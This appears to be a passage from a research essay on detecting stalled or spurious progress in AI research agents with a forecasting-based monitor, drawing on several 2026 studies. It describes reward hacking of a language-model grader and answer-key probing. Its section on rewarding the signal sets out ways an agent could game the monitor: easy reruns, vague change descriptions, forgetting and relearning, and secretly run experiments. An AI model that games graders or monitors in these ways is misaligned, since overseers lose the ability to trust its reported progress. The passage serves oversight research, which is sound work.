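Suppose an agent is improving an image classifier, and the scores of any one design vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each error in the table is the standard deviation of the observer's forecasting errors, in percentage points. If the forecasting errors follow a normal distribution and the observer states its uncertainty correctly, the average gain is log₂ (error without log / error with log).

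| Experiments | What the agent does | Error without log | Error with log | Gain per experiment | Bits above the noise | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Begins to learn which settings matter | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 72.0% |
| 21–40 | Learns how the settings interact | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 74.0% |
| 41–60 | Resubmits its best design with new seeds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 75.9% |
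| 61–80 | Tries unrelated changes and learns nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.58 | 75.9% |

The best score rises by almost 2 points during the resubmissions, although the design's true accuracy stays at 74%. The observer's gain drops to zero immediately because the observer already knows the design's average score and its noise, so the log adds no information.

The gain is also zero during the stall, so the overseer needs the "Bits above the noise" column, which shows how far the observer's forecasts with the log still are from the best possible ones. The forecasts had no room to improve in experiments 41–60, but they did in experiments 61–80, and the agent's work didn't help to improve them.

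With only 20 experiments per row, these averages are rough. If the observer makes the best use of the log, the gain has a standard error of about 0.19 bits in the first row and 0.28 in the second. An overseer could be confident about the gain of 1.00 but not the gain of 0.32.

An overseer who checks after every experiment will also see more chance fluctuations than one who checks once. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides confidence intervals that remain valid however often the overseer checks and whenever they decide to stop. The main theorems require bounded scores, but a logarithmic score has no lower bound. Requiring the observer to give every bin a probability of at least 0.1% solves this by keeping the gain within about 10 bits of zero.

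These intervals can take a long time to settle a close comparison. Choe and Ramdas compared two forecasters over 25,165 baseball games, and the interval didn't consistently favor one of them until about the 10,000th game. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the agent has stopped learning. The overseer should raise an alarm only once the whole interval lies below the smallest gain worth having, perhaps 0.2 bits.

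### How well language models forecast experiments

The monitor depends on an observer that can learn from a log. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. A language model predicted how much various changes would improve an AI system, with and without records of other experiments on the same system. Across five research settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.51 without the records to 0.77 with them. In one setting, 34 records were enough to raise the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

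The records mattered more than the choice of model. In tests on one setting, the worst of 13 models with records (0.64) ranked the changes better than the best model without them (0.62). However, Wang and colleagues asked for single estimates instead of probabilities. Their records also came from a large collection of experiments, and an observer can probably learn more from those than from the log of an agent that keeps repeating itself.

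Models forecast fairly well even without any records. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict the effects of 269 ideas. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49 with the outcomes. Models did not favor their own ideas, so the observer could perhaps be the same model as the agent, though the two would then share any blind spots.

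*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier experiments from the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each to find the smallest error a perfect forecaster would make. Using the run's most recent score as the forecast gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and noise alone gave 0.21. The best models closed about half of that gap.

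Agents' own forecasts would be a weaker basis for the monitor. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents stated a range for each score before the experiment, and the result fell inside it only 32% to 61% of the time. When it fell outside, the agent had usually been too optimistic. The forecasts never became more accurate over a run, so a monitor based on them would show no learning even in a productive run. In *rTaste* (2026), agents' reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over a judge that saw only the original paper and the agents' plans when predicting the results of the agents' own experiments.

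The monitor forecasts the result of a particular experiment because the curve of best scores is hard to forecast. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the rest of a single agent's progress curve no better than a flat line would have. The curves had long level stretches, and the models predicted gains that never came.

### Which kinds of spurious progress it would flag

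| Spurious progress | What the monitor would show | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky score from many reruns | No gain, and errors no larger than the noise | Yes |
| Lucky score from one run of a new design | A single surprising result | Only after a retest |
| Finding that earlier findings imply | High gain, but errors no larger than the noise | Yes |
| Finding already well known in the field | Little gain, because the observer can predict it without the log | Usually |
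| Idle activity | No gain | Yes, after a delay |
| Average that hides a loss | Ordinary gain | Only with a forecast for each part |
| Reward hacking | Often a rising gain | No |

The gain can stay high even when new findings are redundant. Once experiments in the log have established that accuracy rises steadily with the amount of training data, the log helps the observer predict every later experiment on the subject, so the gain stays high long after the agent has stopped learning. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by updating the prior with earlier findings. The monitor would reveal this redundancy because the observer's forecasts would already be as accurate as the noise allows.

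An agent that learned something useful early on but has since stalled on new questions is harder to detect, because its old lessons still improve the observer's forecasts a little. The observer could make a third forecast using a copy of the log that ends 20 experiments earlier. If this forecast is as accurate as the one made with the current log, the last 20 experiments added nothing that helps the observer forecast the present work.

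An average can hide a loss in one part of the results, so the overseer must decide in advance which parts matter. For the medical scans in an earlier example, the observer would forecast accuracy separately for common and rare conditions. But the gain shows only whether the log makes the results more predictable. An agent could learn to predict accurately that its changes will harm performance on scans of rare conditions, so the overseer must also read the scores.

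### Learning the wrong thing

Reward hacking is the hardest case because the agent may really be learning. Suppose an agent writes summaries of scientific papers, and a language model grades them out of 100. The agent discovers that the grader gives extra points to summaries that open with a confident conclusion, and it tests how many points different openings earn. With the log, the observer's error in predicting the grade falls from 6 points to 2, a gain of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per experiment. An agent that had learned to write better summaries could produce the same numbers.

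The signal might even be strongest for the worst behavior. If an agent works out a test's correct answers by changing one answer at a time, the observer can learn those answers from the agent's log. The observer can then predict each new score almost perfectly, but without the log it can only guess.

The problem lies in what the agent is learning about, so a better statistical formula wouldn't solve it. A second measurement that the agent never sees can partly help the overseer. In the example, people could rate every tenth summary, and the observer would forecast those ratings with and without the log. A gain of 1.6 bits on the grader's scores and none on the human ratings would suggest that the agent had learned about the grader.

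This check has limits. A run of 200 summaries would yield only 20 human ratings. Confident openings may impress people too, in which case the human ratings would have the same flaw as the main score. And if good human ratings were easy to get, the overseer would have used them as the main score from the start. The monitor can therefore show that an agent has learned something, but the overseer still has to find out what it learned.

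### False alarms on good research

Slow progress and long plateaus can set off false alarms here, as they can with other measures of learning progress. For example, Donoway and colleagues describe a learner that must see an example of every concept in a task before it can generalize. If there are ten concepts and each example covers one at random, the learner will need 29 examples on average. An alarm that triggers after 20 experiments without gain would usually be too early.

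Knowledge that applies to only a few experiments is also easy to miss. A rule that saves 1 bit in a tenth of the experiments adds only 0.1 bits to the average, which is less than the standard error in the example above.

A breakthrough can even look like a failure. Suppose the log contains 30 failed attempts to change a network's basic structure, and the 31st works. After reading the log, the observer might give this result a probability of 3%, compared with 12% without it. The gain at the moment of discovery is then −2 bits. Forecasters also tend to underestimate large effects. In Bansal and colleagues' study, when a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, the best model typically predicted 1.2.

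A large negative gain should therefore lead to a retest instead of a halt. If the result holds up, having it in the log should soon make the gain on related experiments positive. If it was luck, the new entry won't help with later forecasts.

Replication causes a different kind of false alarm, because a careful researcher repeats experiments whose results are easy to predict. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured how much scores varied in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Penalizing repetition would discourage agents from replicating results, which they already rarely do. Instead, the agent could declare replications in advance, and the monitor could exempt a limited number of them, perhaps five in every 50 experiments.

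### What happens if the signal becomes a reward

All of this assumes that nobody rewards the agent for a high gain. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong when a forecaster supplies the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, they trained a model to propose improvements to other language models and rewarded each proposal according to a second model's forecast of how well it would do. Training favored proposals that the forecaster overrated. When the forecaster had only a fixed set of records, its rankings eventually became worse than random.

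The researchers largely prevented this by regularly running some of the proposals the forecaster rated highest and adding the real results to its records. The trained model's proposals then improved results on new tasks involving standard language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6-sol. But that study rewarded the predicted size of an improvement, while the monitor's gain measures how much a log helps with prediction, which an agent could exploit in other ways.

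The agent could choose experiments that are easy to predict for anyone who has the log, such as reruns of 20 old designs with the same seeds. The observer with the log would copy the earlier results, while the observer without it would have to guess, so each rerun would earn several bits. The first observer's forecasts would be almost perfect, so the overseer could spot this the same way as a redundant finding.

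The agent could also make the comparison forecast worse by describing its changes vaguely and putting the important details only in the log. The observer without the log would then predict poorly, and the log would look more valuable than it is. The overseer can prevent this by taking the description directly from the code.

An agent could also inflate its reward by forgetting and relearning if the reward counts only increases in knowledge. Suppose it settles a question worth 1 bit, deletes the entry and settles the question again. After ten rounds it has earned 10 bits for one discovery. A permanent log prevents this, but it doesn't stop an agent from running an experiment in secret and then logging the outcome as a hint for the observer, so the overseer must also control access to the computers.

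*The Little Scientist* warns that grading an agent's predictions would give the agent a second target to optimize, and that a higher grade would not necessarily mean better work.

### What an alarm is worth

When real improvements are rare, most of the changes that even an accurate check passes can be false positives. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes, of which 20 are real improvements, and a check passes 80% of the real improvements and 5% of the rest. It passes 16 real improvements and 34 other changes, so only about one in three of the changes it passes is a real improvement.

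| Check | Real improvements accepted | Others accepted | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 80% of real improvements and 5% of the rest | 16 | 34 | 32% |
| Passes 80% and 1% | 16 | 6.8 | 70% |
| Passes 80% and 5%, and must be passed twice | 12.8 | 1.7 | 88% |
| Passes 26% and 5% | 5.2 | 34 | 13% |

Requiring each improvement to pass a second check helps most, but it rejects more than a third of the real improvements. The calculation also assumes that the two checks have independent errors. Retesting with new seeds makes errors due to luck nearly independent, but a quirk in the grader will cause the same error both times.

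The last row uses rates from *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), in which agents had to decide whether financial returns were predictable. The agents' own verdicts included many false positives. A fixed statistical test, applied instead to forecasts submitted by three commercial agents, lowered the false positive rate to 5% or less but detected only 25% to 28% of the weak real effects.

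The same arithmetic applies to alarms about failing runs. Zhao and colleagues tested monitors on ordinary training runs and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Excluding a rule based on the measurement that also defined many of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of failing runs before they failed. If 10 of 100 runs are failing, this monitor would flag about four of them and 18 healthy ones. Halting every flagged run would make sense only if letting a failing run continue does at least four times as much harm as stopping a healthy one. Reading the log after a false alarm does far less harm than stopping a healthy run, so even a weak alarm could be worth having for deciding which logs to read.

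### Who should read the signal?

The best argument for leaving the monitor to an overseer is that agents tend not to build good alarms for themselves. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), agents wrote programs for games, service management and office work, along with checks meant to detect problems. The researchers then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. In four of five domains, the agents' checks missed at least half of the failures. In three of those domains, a simple outside rule that watched for a drop in successes missed only 7% to 9%.

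That rule wouldn't transfer directly to an open research project, which has no normal success rate to compare with. A more general outside monitor also missed few failures in those three domains, but it raised alarms for 52% to 69% of the programs that still worked after a change. An overseer also has the advantage of being able to compare runs. Zhao and colleagues couldn't forecast a single agent's progress, but models given the early parts of several runs ranked tasks by how much improvement remained, with a correlation of about 0.7.

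The case for letting the agent use the signal is that it can act on it immediately. The agent can tell whether a repeated experiment is a replication, and it can drop a bad idea before using any computing time. Wang and colleagues used forecasts to choose 24 experiments over eight rounds, and starting with records from the same system raised the best improvement found by 15.8%. When Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.0 more time to think between experiments, it began writing down numerical predictions and stopping conditions, and it also read more widely. It used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, though the uncertainty range included the possibility of no improvement.

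Agents may also be better at monitoring themselves than their first attempts suggest. Cao and colleagues told one agent, Codex, that it would be called back to fix a problem only if its own checks caught it. The share of failures those checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in one domain and from 95% to 0% in another. Three open-weight models given the same information still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

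The evidence favors having the overseer detect problems and the agent fix them. When Cao and colleagues sent Codex back to failures its checks had missed, it fixed 69 of 77 in one domain and all 92 in two others. It did about as well with no explanation as with a full report, so an overseer could ask an agent to reconsider its approach without revealing the signal, which would make the signal harder to game. However, the researchers had excluded tasks that became impossible, whereas a stalled research agent may be working on a question that has no answer.
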